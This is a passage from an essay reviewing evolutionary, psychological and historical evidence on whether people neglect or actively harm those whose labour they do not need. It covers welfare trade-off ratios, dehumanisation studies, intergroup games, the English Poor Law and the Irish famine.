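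Tooby and Cosmides apply the same reasoning to injury. An animal can influence others by rewarding helpful acts or punishing harmful ones. They expect animals to have evolved ways of using injury to force others to take their interests into account. A person who can neither reward nor punish lacks this leverage and is in much the same position as Hume's weak creatures.

### Fairness among people who can leave

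*A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013), by Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber, attributes the origin of fairness to partner choice. If people can choose whom to cooperate with, they have to compete to be chosen. Someone who keeps too much of the proceeds loses partners, while someone who gives too much away does worse than others. People therefore do best by offering a partner about as much as the partner could get elsewhere.

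A hunter working alone might catch six kilograms of meat a day, while he and an equally good partner might catch sixteen between them. If each could easily find another partner just as good, neither will accept much less than eight. If a man who cannot hunt joins the hunter instead, the catch is still six kilograms, so any meat he receives is a gift, and nobody else will offer him more to join them. Competition for partners therefore pushes people to treat contributors fairly, roughly in proportion to what they contribute, but does not push them towards any particular treatment of those who contribute nothing.

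Baumard and his colleagues think selection produced people who care about fairness for its own sake, rather than people who only pretend to be fair in order to attract partners. Someone who pretends risks discovery, and a reputation is hard to repair, so the safest way to seem fair is to be fair. They also treat mutual aid as a form of cooperation, because everyone gains if whoever can easily rescue another person does so.

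Such sincerity may do little for people with nothing to offer. Someone who honestly believes that shares should match contributions can conclude that a person who contributed nothing is owed nothing. This is close to what Buchanan called justice as reciprocity. Mutual aid covers more people, including a healthy hunter who may one day break a leg, but someone who will always need rescue and never provide it would be a poor partner. To include that person, people have to care about something besides fair exchange.

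### Weighing another person's welfare

Psychologists often express how much one person cares about another as a welfare trade-off ratio, the weight that a person gives to the other's welfare relative to their own. They estimate it by asking people to choose repeatedly between a sum of money for themselves and a different sum for someone else. If *w* is the weight, *b* the benefit to the other person and *c* the cost to oneself, a person helps when

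*w* × *b* > *c*

The formula resembles Hamilton's rule in biology, which uses genetic relatedness instead of *w* and measures benefits and costs in reproductive success. The psychological weight *w* can depend on kinship, but also on friendship, usefulness or fear of retaliation. A weight of 1 means caring about someone as much as about oneself, and a negative weight means wanting the person to be worse off.

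The table uses invented weights of 0.5 for a valued friend, 0.01 for a stranger and −0.2 for an enemy. Each cell shows the value of an act to the person deciding, who acts if that value is above zero.

| Act | Friend (0.5) | Stranger (0.01) | Enemy (−0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up 10 to benefit the other by 100 | 50 − 10 = 40, yes | 1 − 10 = −9, no | −20 − 10 = −30, no |
| Give up 0.5 to benefit the other by 100 | 50 − 0.5 = 49.5, yes | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, yes | −20 − 0.5 = −20.5, no |
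| Gain 5 in a way that harms the other by 100 | 5 − 50 = −45, no | 5 − 1 = 4, yes | 5 + 20 = 25, yes |
| Give up 10 to harm the other by 100 | −50 − 10 = −60, no | −1 − 10 = −11, no | 20 − 10 = 10, yes |

In the first row, the stranger with a weight of 0.01 receives no help, although they would gain ten times what the helper would lose. Nobody gives anything up to hurt the stranger either, because they would gain nothing by it. A weight near zero therefore predicts neglect rather than the deliberate harm that a negative weight predicts. It also permits incidental harm. In the third row, a person would destroy 100 units of the stranger's welfare to gain 5, much as a company might flood an inhabited valley for a reservoir.

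Indifference and hostility also differ when someone else offers to help. If an outsider gives the enemy a benefit of 100, the person who hates him loses 20 and would give up as much as 20 to stop the gift. If the same gift goes to the stranger, the person who is indifferent to him would give up nothing to stop it and is even very slightly pleased. So blocking aid is better evidence of hostility than failing to provide it.

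However, even a tiny positive weight can save someone's life. In the second row, the stranger receives the same help as the friend because *c* is so small. The cost *c* measures lost welfare, not money, so giving up a coin usually means a smaller *c* for a rich person than for a poor one. This matters for how very rich owners would treat people they do not need. Someone would refuse even a trivial effort to save a stranger's life only if they gave the stranger a weight of exactly zero, and very few people seem to be like that.

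The formula describes how people choose but does not explain why a weight is low. Evolution could explain it in at least two ways. People may have mechanisms that lower the weight once someone stops being useful, as the banker's paradox suggests. Or the weight may start near zero and rise only when something raises it, such as kinship, a shared task or a friendship. Tooby and Cosmides give a reason to take the second explanation seriously. A living body can go wrong in vastly more ways than it can be improved, so mechanisms for harming others evolve easily, while mechanisms for helping them rarely evolve. If so, people would be indifferent by default and would need no special adaptation for it.

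The two explanations predict the same treatment of a distant stranger, but they differ over someone whom others once valued. If people continually adjust how much they care about someone to how useful that person is, a worker who loses his place in the economy should also lose the concern of his former colleagues. If friendship and a shared life lastingly increase concern, those who know him should go on caring, and the people most at risk of indifference are those who never had such ties.

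Robertson, Delton and colleagues (2014), in *Keeping the benefits of group cooperation*, describe anger as a response to others who place too little weight on one's welfare. An angry person can get others to give it more weight by threatening to stop cooperating. The threat fails if nobody needs that cooperation, so economically superfluous people may have good reason to be angry and still gain nothing by it.

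### Two tests of separate causes

If exclusion for uselessness and exclusion for cheating differ, people should react to them differently. Robertson and colleagues tested this from the excluded person's perspective. In their first study, 279 undergraduates imagined that they belonged to a close-knit acting troupe, basketball team or restaurant staff, and that the others had asked them to stop coming for one of five reasons: free-riding, inability to contribute, an infectious illness, disrupting the group's coordination, or having considered leaving. The students rated how strongly they would feel various emotions and ranked five ways of winning the group back.

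Students who imagined being excluded for free-riding expected to feel guilt and shame. Those who imagined being unable to contribute expected anger, with some guilt, though less than the students who imagined free-riding. Those who imagined having an infection expected anger and disgust at the group and very little guilt. A statistical procedure could identify the reason for exclusion from a student's pattern of emotions 46 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. When Robertson and colleagues classified each student using a procedure fitted only to the other students' answers, it was right 42 per cent of the time.

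The strategies distinguished the causes less well, predicting the reason for exclusion 39 per cent of the time. Strategies for inability did not differ significantly from those for free-riding, and in both cases students favoured apologising and working harder. Working harder makes sense for a free-rider, but it does not help someone who cannot do the work or whose work nobody wants. Robertson and colleagues note that groups may mistake people who cannot contribute for free-riders, in which case visible effort could at least correct the mistake.

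A second study, of 219 undergraduates, compared only free-riding and infection, and the two were much easier to tell apart. The cause could be identified from emotions 92 per cent of the time and from strategies 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But the study left out inability, the cause most similar to being superfluous.

These results support the idea that people experience different kinds of exclusion differently, but they are much weaker evidence about neglect. The students imagined being excluded and did not exclude anyone, so the studies did not directly measure how the group would feel. Robertson and colleagues also describe the inability in their scenario as temporary, and the others had been the student's friends. People might respond differently to a permanent loss of usefulness, or to a group that had never cared about them. General reasoning could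 also produce the same answers without an evolved set of responses, since most people know that apologising suits a free-rider better than a patient.

In *A General, Theory-Based Measure of Stigmatization*, Newman, Tang and Bakina (2021) studied the people who exclude others, using a questionnaire they based on Kurzban and Leary's theory. The General Evolutionary Motives for Stigmatization scale, or GEMS, has 25 statements about a lack of mental resources (six), a lack of material resources (five), dishonesty (five), danger (five) and contagion (four). In two studies, participants rated groups such as poor people, people with physical or intellectual disabilities, former prisoners and people with HIV. The second study also included an average person for comparison.

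The statements about danger cover, for example, whether members of a group seem dangerous. A statement about material resources covers whether the participant would be reluctant to share belongings with people who may be unable to repay the favour. A group can therefore score low on the scale for danger and high for lacking resources. A questionnaire that measured only overall dislike would not show this difference.

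The subscales give separate scores, but the perceptions they measure are correlated. In the first study, all the correlations between the five subscales were positive, and all but one were significant at the 0.001 level. In the second, all were positive, and those that did not involve contagion were significant at the same level. People who saw a group as lacking resources also tended to see it as more dangerous. Newman and colleagues warn that the size of these correlations depends on which groups a study includes, so these two perceptions might be less correlated in a sample with more harmless groups. For now, the scale can be used to look for exclusion based on low value alone, but it does not show how common such exclusion is.

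Some of the statements also mix low value with threat. The material resources subscale measures whether participants worry that members of the group are jealous of what the participants have, which is closer to fear than to indifference. Newman and colleagues found that the scale, together with a measure of humanitarian and egalitarian values, could predict ambivalent feelings about stigmatised groups. Ambivalence also differs from indifference, because a person with mixed feelings about a group is paying attention to it. Any questionnaire has difficulty measuring indifference, because people have to think about a group to answer questions about it.

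### Care for people who cannot repay

People look after others who seem unable to give anything back, and some evolutionary researchers think they have done so for a very long time. The title of Barclay and van Vugt's chapter, *The Evolutionary Psychology of Human Pro-sociality: Adaptations, Byproducts, and Mistakes*, lists three possible origins for such kindness. In any given example, though, the person receiving care may have been useful in a way that is easy to miss.

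Maasai herders in East Africa have a form of friendship called *osotua*, which literally means umbilical cord. An *osotua* partner may ask for livestock or other help only when in real need, and only for as much as they need. The other gives if this would not endanger their own household. Neither keeps count of what they have given. In *Risk-Pooling and Herd Survival* (2011), Athena Aktipis, Lee Cronk and Rolando de Aguiar simulated pairs of herders who lost animals at random. The simulated herds survived longer when partners followed *osotua* rules than when they exchanged nothing.

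Hidden usefulness can explain *osotua* well. Disease and drought do not strike every herd at the same time, so a herder who asks for help this year may be able to give it next year. Both partners can gain even if they ignore debts, just as people benefit from fire insurance even if they never have a fire. The simulation works because both partners own cattle and can recover. It does not cover a man who would never own a herd again, although real partners who have come to love each other might continue to support him.

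Ancient skeletons are better evidence on this point, because some belong to people who could not have recovered. Shanidar 1, a Neanderthal man from a cave in Iraq, lived for years after losing the use of his right arm and probably most or all of the sight in one eye. Lorna Tilley and Marc Oxenham, in *Survival Against the Odds* (2011), studied a young man who died about 4,000 years ago at Man Bac in Vietnam. They concluded that disease had paralysed him in adolescence and that he lived for roughly another decade with at best limited use of his arms. Someone must have fed, cleaned and moved him throughout that time.

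The anthropologist Katherine Dettwyler urged caution in *Can Paleopathology Provide Evidence for "Compassion"?* (1991). A disabled person may have minded children, made tools or known where to find water, and bones do not show whether others treated him kindly. Her objection is strong for Shanidar 1, who could still walk and had one good arm. It is much weaker for the man at Man Bac, since it is hard to think of work he could have done that would have made up for ten years of nursing.

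Caring for him may have had other hidden benefits. The carers were probably his relatives, and kinship could have led them to value his welfare highly whether or not he was useful. They may also have earned a reputation for loyalty that made other people want them as partners. If so, he was useful because helping him displayed their loyalty, a limited kind of usefulness that might still keep someone alive. The skeleton cannot show how often people gave such care, because those abandoned soon after an injury would have died before their bones could show years of healing and reveal their disability.

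Michael Tomasello and colleagues propose a broader theory in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2012), in which early humans came to depend on foraging together and so had a stake in one another's survival. A hunter whose only partner starved would soon go hungry too. People who felt real concern for their partners would have done better than those who did not. Later, as groups grew and competed, people's concern widened to include group members they hardly knew.

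The theory explicitly uses other people's usefulness to explain why concern evolved, but this does not mean people feel concern only for those who are useful now. Evolved desires often continue after the original benefit has gone, as when couples who use contraception still want sex. Felix Warneken and Tomasello found in 2006 that 18-month-old toddlers would often pick up a dropped object for an unfamiliar adult who could not reach it, without any reward. Toddlers probably do not work out whether the adult will be a good partner.

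If sympathy works in this way, it could protect a useless person whom others meet face to face, but it offers much less to someone they never see. *Osotua* partners know each other, the man at Man Bac lived among the people who nursed him, and the toddlers could see the adult reaching. These cases are consistent with people giving almost no weight to strangers out of sight. But they count against the idea that people drop their companions as soon as they stop being useful, because the family at Man Bac cared for the man for about ten years.

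## Do experiments separate indifference from hostility?

Experiments get closer than skeletons to separating indifference from hostility, because a psychologist can change one fact about a target, such as whether it is dangerous or useful, and see whether people treat it differently. A skeleton can show that someone received years of care, but not whether the carers would have done as much for a stranger or someone they feared. The targets in the relevant studies include a beetle, sweatshop workers and fans of a rival football club.

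### Opotow's beetle

In a 1993 experiment, Opotow varied how similar a beetle seemed to people, how useful it was and how severely its interests conflicted with theirs. Few people have strong feelings about a particular beetle, so a short description can make one seem needy, useful or harmful. According to *Justice seems not to be for all*, participants who read about a harmful, expendable beetle were less willing to protect it.

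A harmful beetle does damage, and people can want it gone for that reason alone, so this result doesn't show that people exclude the useless. To isolate uselessness, an experimenter would also need a beetle that did neither good nor harm. The same review, citing a 1995 work by Opotow, reports that perceived similarity did not by itself lead people to include the beetle in their scope of justice. When the conflict was mild, however, participants who saw the beetle as similar to themselves were more likely to think that fairness applied to it.

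In her 1994 study, Opotow had 432 high school students allocate a resource to a beetle and rate attitudes that defined their scope of justice. She expected similarity, usefulness and need to affect protection of the beetle indirectly, through the scope of justice. For example, students who saw the beetle as useful would be more inclined to think that fairness applied to it, and would protect it for that reason. To test this, she used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two measurements runs through a third, here the scope of justice.

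| What students perceived in the beetle | Link with the scope of justice | Link with protection |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Inclusion | More protection, by way of inclusion |
| Intelligence | Exclusion | Less protection, by way of exclusion |
| Complexity | Inclusion | None found |
| Usefulness | Did not carry the effect | Strong and direct |

Usefulness had a large effect on protection, but not by changing the scope of justice, which is how Opotow had predicted it would work. Presumably the students looked after a useful beetle as a farmer looks after a tractor, without thinking they owed it fairness. If people treat one another in the same way, someone who stops being useful loses the protection that came from usefulness but keeps any that came from moral standing. Most people have much more moral standing than a beetle, which has very little.

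The result for need is more encouraging, since people without work or income often need help badly. But the students were thinking about the beetle because Opotow had asked them to, and people cannot respond to a need they don't know about. The result for complexity illustrates that people can believe fairness applies to a creature and still do nothing for it. The review of the scope of justice likewise distinguishes believing that fairness applies to a group from being willing to share resources with it or make sacrifices for it.

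The finding on intelligence surprised Opotow, who had expected intelligence to count in the beetle's favour as a form of similarity. Perhaps a clever insect seems better able to look after itself, or more of a pest. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because it related students' perceptions to their other answers without establishing causes. Its findings also may not apply to fellow citizens who have lost their jobs, since they, unlike beetles, have been part of the workforce and the electorate.

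### "The rules don't cover them" and "they deserve it"

In *Distinguishing two meanings of moral exclusion*, James Olson and colleagues distinguish the belief that moral rules do not cover a group from the belief that its members deserve bad treatment. They report two experiments, whose results were compatible with both beliefs. They also found preliminary evidence that some conditions are more likely to lead to one belief than to the other.

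Indifference and hostility go with different motives. *Justice seems not to be for all* suggests that when justice seems irrelevant to a group, people may harm its members to serve their own interests. Suppose two landlords each leave a family's heating broken. One is saving money and has never considered whether he owes the family anything. The other thinks his tenants are bad people who ought to be cold. If the city offered to pay for the repair, only the second landlord would have a reason to refuse. An experiment that measured only whether people helped would give both landlords the same score, because both left their tenants cold.

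Coryn and Borshuk's 2006 study, which the review also describes, gives an example of people believing that a group deserves bad treatment. American participants had to include a Muslim American family in their scope of justice or exclude it. Those who excluded the family tended to justify this by citing international conflicts, such as the terrorist attacks on the United States, and often spoke of revenge. They seem to have had many reasons for thinking the family deserved exclusion, whereas someone who thought justice irrelevant to the family would not have needed one.

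People can also avoid an obligation without holding either belief. Opotow and Weiss found in 2000 that people in environmental disputes described themselves as clean, or as insignificant polluters, and so concluded that the problem had nothing to do with them. A person can do this while accepting that the victims have rights. Some neglect of superfluous people might also happen because each person thinks someone else is responsible. If so, teaching people that all human beings have equal worth would not help much.

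### Warmth, competence and neglect

Susan Fiske and colleagues developed the stereotype content model, a theory that people judge a social group by its warmth (whether its intentions towards them are good or bad) and its competence (whether it can carry those intentions out). According to *Intergroup Relations During the Refugee Crisis*, which applies the theory to asylum seekers, people see a group as colder if it seems to compete with them, and as more competent if it has power and wealth.

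Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007), in *The BIAS Map* ("behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes"), extended the model from stereotypes to behaviour. They ran two correlational studies with 616 participants, including a representative American sample, and two experiments with 350. Perceived warmth predicted whether people were inclined to help a group or to attack and harass it, while perceived competence predicted whether they were inclined to associate with it or neglect it. Emotions predicted these inclinations more strongly than stereotypes did.

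| How people see the group | Example | Emotion | Active response | Passive response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | Middle-class people | Admiration | Help | Association |
| Warm and incompetent | Old or disabled people | Pity | Help | Neglect |
| Cold and competent | Rich people | Envy | Attack | Association |
| Cold and incompetent | Homeless people, drug addicts | Contempt or disgust | Attack | Neglect |

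The map treats neglect as separate from attack, not as a weaker form of it, which makes it useful for the question of irrelevance. People tend to attack envied groups but not neglect them. They both help and neglect pitied groups, because the two responses come from separate judgements. An old widow, for example, seems to wish nobody any harm, so people approve of her pension and would step in if someone were robbing her. She also seems to have little ability or status, so they don't seek out her company or ask what she thinks.

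The map would predict this mixture of help and neglect if people saw those whose labour nobody needed as warm but incompetent. But *The different faces of mental illness stigma* places homeless people among the groups seen as both cold and incompetent, which people are therefore inclined both to attack and to avoid. American studies using the model have put welfare recipients there too. This may be because perceived coldness depends on perceived competition. A claimant who wishes no one harm can still seem to be competing for taxpayers' money, so dependence makes a person look hostile as well as incapable. Ratings of warmth and competence therefore cannot cleanly separate people seen as useless from people seen as a threat.

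The evidence that people see the poor as cold is mixed. *Not all poor are equal* cites research in which people rated the poor low on both warmth and competence, but also later work in which they saw the poor as incompetent yet more sociable than the rich. In *Affective and Cognitive Orientations in Intergroup Perception*, about 180 participants rated groups on scales where zero was neutral. They gave old people 0.79 for competence and 1.60 for warmth, Germans 3.04 for competence but only 0.59 for warmth, and homeless people −1.50 for competence. Across all the groups, the only clearly negative ratings were for the competence of groups that count as cold and incompetent in the model. Homeless people are one of these groups, but the participants did not clearly see them as ill-intentioned and may only have seen them as less warm than other groups.

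The map also has no position for superfluous people, because competence is not the same as usefulness. A skilled translator remains competent after software has taken over her work. If people infer competence from status, she may lose their respect once she loses her income, but the 2007 studies did not set out to test this. The map has no position for groups that arouse no feeling, either. The studies also measured what people were inclined to do, and feeling inclined to help old people is much easier than actually helping them.

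### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

A link between seeing people as less than human and treating them badly could reflect hatred, indifference or both. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, tried to separate these possibilities. They defined dehumanisation narrowly as failing to recognise that someone has a mind, with plans, pains and emotions. Calling someone a rat did not count, because people often use such insults to humiliate a victim they know will understand the insult.

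Rai and colleagues distinguished instrumental violence from moral violence. In instrumental violence, people knowingly harm a victim to get something else, without necessarily wanting the victim to suffer. In moral violence, they harm victims they think deserve it. The researchers reasoned that ignoring a victim's mind should make instrumental violence easier by removing a source of sympathy, but should not increase moral violence, since there is little satisfaction in punishing people who cannot suffer or understand why they are being punished.

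The first two of the five reported experiments were really attitude surveys. In the first, 187 people rated their approval of either sweatshop goods and animal experiments or executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers, then rated the victims' mental capacities. People who attributed less mental capacity to the sweatshop workers and animals approved more of the practices that harmed them, with a moderate correlation of −0.39. For the murderers and soldiers, the correlation was close to zero (−0.01).

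These practices differ in many ways besides motive, so the second survey, of 101 people, used only military drone strikes. In one version the strikes killed Iraqi civilians as collateral damage, and in the other they killed Islamic State terrorists. The more humanity people saw in the civilians, the less they supported the strikes (a correlation of −0.34), but this was not true for the terrorists (0.11). The difference between the two correlations was statistically significant in both surveys.

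Only the third study changed how human a victim seemed and measured the effect on people's willingness to harm him. In it, 363 people imagined they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that the stranger was a man, while others read that he was called John, had brown hair and eyes, and was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure.

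| Reason for breaking the thumb | Willingness if he is "a man" | Willingness if he is John |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| His part in prostitution | 4.04 | 4.13 |

The description significantly reduced people's willingness to hurt him for money but did not significantly change their willingness to punish him. But the claim that dehumanisation matters more for one kind of violence than the other depends on the difference between those two effects, which was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.086). The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests, although the surveys point in the same direction.

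In the fourth study, 352 people read about a stranger, and some imagined harming him. Those who imagined doing it for money then attributed less of a mind to him than people who read a matching story without the harm, but those who imagined punishing him for immoral behaviour did not. In the fifth study, people who imagined punishing someone with few human qualities attributed more of a mind to him. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* notes that the sociologist Luft has argued from the Rwandan genocide and the Holocaust that dehumanising language can follow violence and help to justify it. If so, the powerful might come to think less of people they have failed to help, even if they had no low opinion of them before.

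FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to replicate *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, and records it as successful. Holzmeister and colleagues carried it out for a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on online experiments selected by a decision market. This makes it less likely that the original finding was a fluke, but one replication does not confirm all five studies or the theory behind them.

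*Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* also offers some related evidence about animals. Participants who came to see animals as more able to feel were less inclined to harm them for human benefit. The results support this indirect effect through the animals' perceived capacity to feel, but the overall differences between the experimental and control groups were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

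The strongest dissent concerns moral violence. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) studied people who openly deny that a group is fully human. In the most widely used measure, participants see silhouettes ranging from an ape-like ancestor on all fours to an upright human, and rate how "evolved" the group is. Critics had objected that these ratings might only express dislike, so Landry and colleagues also measured dislike and tested whether dehumanisation still predicted support for violence.

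Researchers pooled 120 sets of earlier results covering 128,022 participants. They then surveyed 3,773 people about conflicts in the United States, Russia and Ukraine, Israel and the Palestinian diaspora, and India, and ran an experiment with another 753 Americans. They concluded that dehumanisation is distinct from dislike, is particularly strongly related to support for violence and can increase that support. They also argue, against Rai and colleagues, that dehumanisation is compatible with violence that people think is right. Someone who regards an enemy as depraved and incapable of change may conclude that killing him is a duty.

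The two teams may disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. People who place a group near the apes are ranking it, and a low rank can express a judgement that the group is dangerous or wicked. Rai and colleagues instead asked whether the victim had thoughts and feelings. Failing to notice that someone has a mind resembles indifference, while open dehumanisation, such as ranking a group near the apes, seems closer to hostile exclusion, even if it is more than dislike.

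On punishment, other evidence favours Rai and colleagues. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* reports six preregistered studies. They first reproduced an earlier finding that people recommend harsher punishments for those in whom they see fewer human traits, then tested how far this was because the traits were desirable. Perceived bad character, rather than a perceived lack of humanity, predicted punishment.

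None of these studies measured neglect. Sweatshop workers are useful to the people who buy what they make, so harm to them is exploitation. The deaths of civilians in a drone strike are incidental harm. Both happen more easily when people give little thought to the victims' minds, and presumably failing to help does too. But refusing to hurt a stranger is different from helping him, and Rai and colleagues asked only about harm.

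### Helping one's own group without hurting another

The social psychologist Marilynn Brewer distinguished in-group love from out-group hate. People may favour their own group because they care about its members, or because they want another group to suffer or do worse. Either motive can leave outsiders badly off. *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (Weisel and Böhm, 2015) cites a review by Anthony Greenwald and Thomas Pettigrew, who concluded that discrimination in America today comes mainly from helping advantaged groups, and less from harming disadvantaged ones.

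Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) designed a game to distinguish these motives. In an example with invented amounts, two groups have three members each, and everyone receives €2. A player can keep the money or put it in a pool that pays €1 to each member of the player's own group. Contributing leaves the player €1 worse off, but the group gains €1 overall. In an older version of the game, each contribution also took €1 from every member of the other group, so nobody could tell whether a contributor wanted to help one group or hurt the other. Halevy and colleagues added a second pool that paid the player's own group the same amount but did not affect the other group.

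When players could contribute only to the harmful pool, contributions came to about 30 per cent. Once they could also contribute to the harmless pool, contributions to the harmful pool fell to about 6 per cent, and total contributions rose. Most of what had looked like aggression therefore seems to have been a wish to help their own group. But these were laboratory groups with no history, so the players had little reason to hate each other.

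Weisel and Böhm repeated the game with real rivals and added a version in which one pool helped the other group at no extra cost. Players in this version could show hostility by withholding help. The first study had 395 fans of four German football clubs, including Borussia Dortmund and Schalke, whose rivalry is particularly bitter. The fans made decisions about €40, but only six, chosen at random, were paid. The second study had 1,550 students who supported mainstream German parties. Some of their opponents supported the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD), which the students regarded as morally objectionable.

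| Choice | Football fans who could harm the other group | Football fans who could help it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Helped own group and spared or helped the other | 56% | 53% |
| Helped own group and harmed or refused to help the other | 23% | 35% |

These figures combine all the opponents, including other fans of the player's own club. Stronger enmity did not make football fans significantly more likely to choose harm, but it did make them more likely to withhold help. Sixty per cent of players refused bitter rivals help that would have cost nothing extra. The students showed the same pattern towards rival mainstream parties. When students faced NPD supporters, about half of contributors chose the harmful pool if there was one, and 85 per cent of contributors withheld free help if they were offered the chance to help instead.

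The game can also test for indifference, although Weisel and Böhm do not use it this way. Both pools paid the player's own group the same amount. A contributor who gave outsiders' welfare no weight would have had no reason to prefer either pool, so a large number of such players should have split about evenly between them. When harm was possible, roughly seven in ten of the football fans who contributed avoided it. Most of them apparently gave the other side's welfare some positive weight, though some were playing against fans of their own club.

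The even split over harming NPD supporters is harder to interpret. Weisel and Böhm take it as strong evidence that people are reluctant to harm even opponents they find immoral. But indifferent players choosing at random would also have split evenly, as would a mixture of players who hated the NPD and players who disliked hurting anyone. The 85 per cent who withheld free help are easier to explain, because indifference would not lead so many people to make the same choice. Most of them probably wanted the other side to do worse, at least relative to their own.

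A failure to help can look like neglect when the motive is hostile. People who would be ashamed to attack a group they dislike may be comfortable doing nothing for it. In society at large, observers would need to know how much people would have had to give up to help before calling their inaction indifference. More hopefully, *Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* reports that an opportunity to help an outside group makes people less inclined to harm it.

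The games provide little direct evidence about superfluous people. Rival football fans and voters are roughly equals, and neither side depends on the other for a living. Researchers have also tended to choose opponents the players were likely to dislike. In *The effects of psychosocial stress on intergroup resource allocation*, for instance, the other group supposedly supported Alternative für Deutschland, a right-wing populist party. Players may also act on what they expect others to do. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* notes that this problem largely disappears in the dictator game, where one player alone decides how to divide a sum and the other has to accept it. The recipient's position is therefore closer to that of people without leverage.

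### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied threat and usefulness independently while using human targets and real costs. Opotow's 1993 experiment varied usefulness, but its target was a beetle, and the low-utility beetle was also harmful. The BIAS map uses competence, which is only loosely related to usefulness. Rai and colleagues varied motives for harm, and Weisel and Böhm varied enmity. The GEMS questionnaire scores danger and lack of resources separately, but it records opinions about existing groups, and respondents do not have to pay to help anyone.

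A better test could use a paid online job in which each participant works with a real assistant. For half the participants, the assistant's work would raise their earnings. For the other half, a computer program would already do that work, so the assistant would add nothing. Independently, half the assistants would have the power to reduce the participant's earnings, and their participants would know that they had used it before. The experimenters would then remove this power, end the job, and tell each participant that the assistant had lost some money through bad luck. After that, nobody could gain or lose from how the assistant responded.

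Each participant would then make three private decisions, one of which the experimenters would carry out:

1. Whether to give up $1 so that the assistant receives $10.
2. Whether to let a charity give the assistant $10, or pay $1 to prevent it.
3. Whether to take an extra $1 in a way that costs the assistant $10.

If only threat mattered, participants would treat harmless assistants the same whether or not they had been useful. If usefulness mattered separately, participants would give up less for harmless assistants who had added nothing, and would more often take the extra dollar at their expense, but would hardly ever pay to stop the charity. If they did pay to stop it, they would seem to resent uselessness itself, and defenders of the threat model could reasonably say that people see a dependant as a kind of parasite.

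The experimenters could also make some assistants useful at first and bring in the program halfway through. This would show whether participants stop caring about people who are no longer useful, as the banker's paradox suggests, or still care about them after working together. An hour online is a weak substitute for years of shared work, so a null result would not prove much.

Inattention is the hardest thing to reproduce, because any question about the assistant makes the participant think about him. Experimenters could send the news of his loss as an optional message and record who opens it. Participants who never opened it would come closer to the neglect at issue than those who read it and decided not to help him. The experimenters would need to show, however, that participants who left the message unopened had not guessed what it contained.

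## What happened in the past to people whom the powerful did not need?

Governments and landowners have often had to decide whether to keep people alive, at real cost to themselves, when they could do without those people's work. Historians can study these decisions, though they cannot vary usefulness and threat one at a time as an experimenter could. The powerful faced this decision in Ireland during the famine of 1845 to 1852, in Bengal in 1943 and in South Africa under apartheid. England before 1834 is a good comparison because the powerful there needed the poor for at least part of the year.

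### Farmers who paid to keep their labourers

From the reign of Elizabeth I, English parishes had to support their own poor out of a local property tax, the poor rate. Spending on relief more than doubled between 1780 and 1820, and England spent a much larger share of its national product on relief than other countries in western Europe did. In *Politics and Welfare*, an essay for Econlib, the economic historian George Boyer attributes much of this to the interests of grain farmers, who could each have up to six votes in parish elections.

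Grain farmers needed many workers at harvest and few in winter. A labourer who could not get through the winter might leave for a town, leaving the farmer short of workers in August. Farmers could prevent this by hiring men for the whole year, or by paying harvest wages high enough to last until spring, but then they bore the entire cost. It was cheaper to lay men off in winter and let the parish support them, because people who hired no labour also paid the poor rate.

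Suppose, as an invented example, that a family needs £30 a year to stay in the parish. A farmer who employs the father all year pays the full £30. If he employs him only in the busy months, he pays £24 and the parish provides the other £6 from the rates. If farmers who hire labour pay two-thirds of the rates, they bear £28 of the total and other ratepayers bear £2.

Boyer (1986), in *The Old Poor Law and the Agricultural Labor Market in Southern England*, tested the idea by estimating equations for relief spending per head, labourers' yearly wages and unemployment across parishes. Relief varied with the crops a parish grew and with the political power of the farmers who hired labour, as his explanation predicts. He concluded that the evidence contradicted the official report behind the 1834 Poor Law reform, which had blamed relief for making labourers idle.

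Usefulness does not fully explain the Poor Law. In *English Poor Laws*, Boyer notes that it also supported widows, old people, the sick and the disabled, many of whom would never work in a harvest again. Farmers may still have benefited if labourers were more willing to stay in a parish that would look after them in old age. But ratepayers may also have thought they had a duty to help their neighbours. In a review of a book by the historian Lynn Lees, Boyer praises her evidence that applicants bargained with officials over what they received, so the poor had some leverage.

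### Ireland, 1845 to 1852

Irish cottiers rented a small plot to grow potatoes and often paid for it with labour. Many small tenants were also useful to landlords as voters, since a holding worth forty shillings a year could carry a vote and tenants usually voted as the landlord wished. Parliament abolished that franchise in 1829. Its repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846 weakened the case for growing grain rather than raising cattle, which needed far fewer workers. British officials and landlords were already calling the rural poor a surplus population before blight destroyed the potato crop.

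The cottiers posed some threat. Secret societies attacked landlords and their agents, and in November 1847 gunmen killed Denis Mahon, a Roscommon landlord who had evicted many of his tenants and shipped others to Canada. A rising in 1848 failed almost at once. The government answered such violence with troops and special laws, but most of the people who died of hunger and fever could not threaten anyone.

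During the Irish famine, the British government at first gave substantial help. It imported maize, employed hundreds of thousands of people on public works, and in the summer of 1847 fed about three million people a day from soup kitchens. It evidently could feed the poor, but that autumn it closed the kitchens and left relief to the Irish Poor Law, which Irish property owners had to fund.

This change gave landlords a strong reason to get rid of poor tenants. According to *Poor Law Amendment Act of 1847 and the Gregory Clause*, officials charged the poor rate on each rented holding, and the landlord had to pay all of it on holdings valued at up to £4. The rate rose as more people needed relief, while starving tenants stopped paying rent. A landlord could end the charge by evicting the family and destroying the house. Unlike English farmers, who had used the rates to share the cost of workers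 they wanted to keep, Irish landlords were paying for tenants they did not want.

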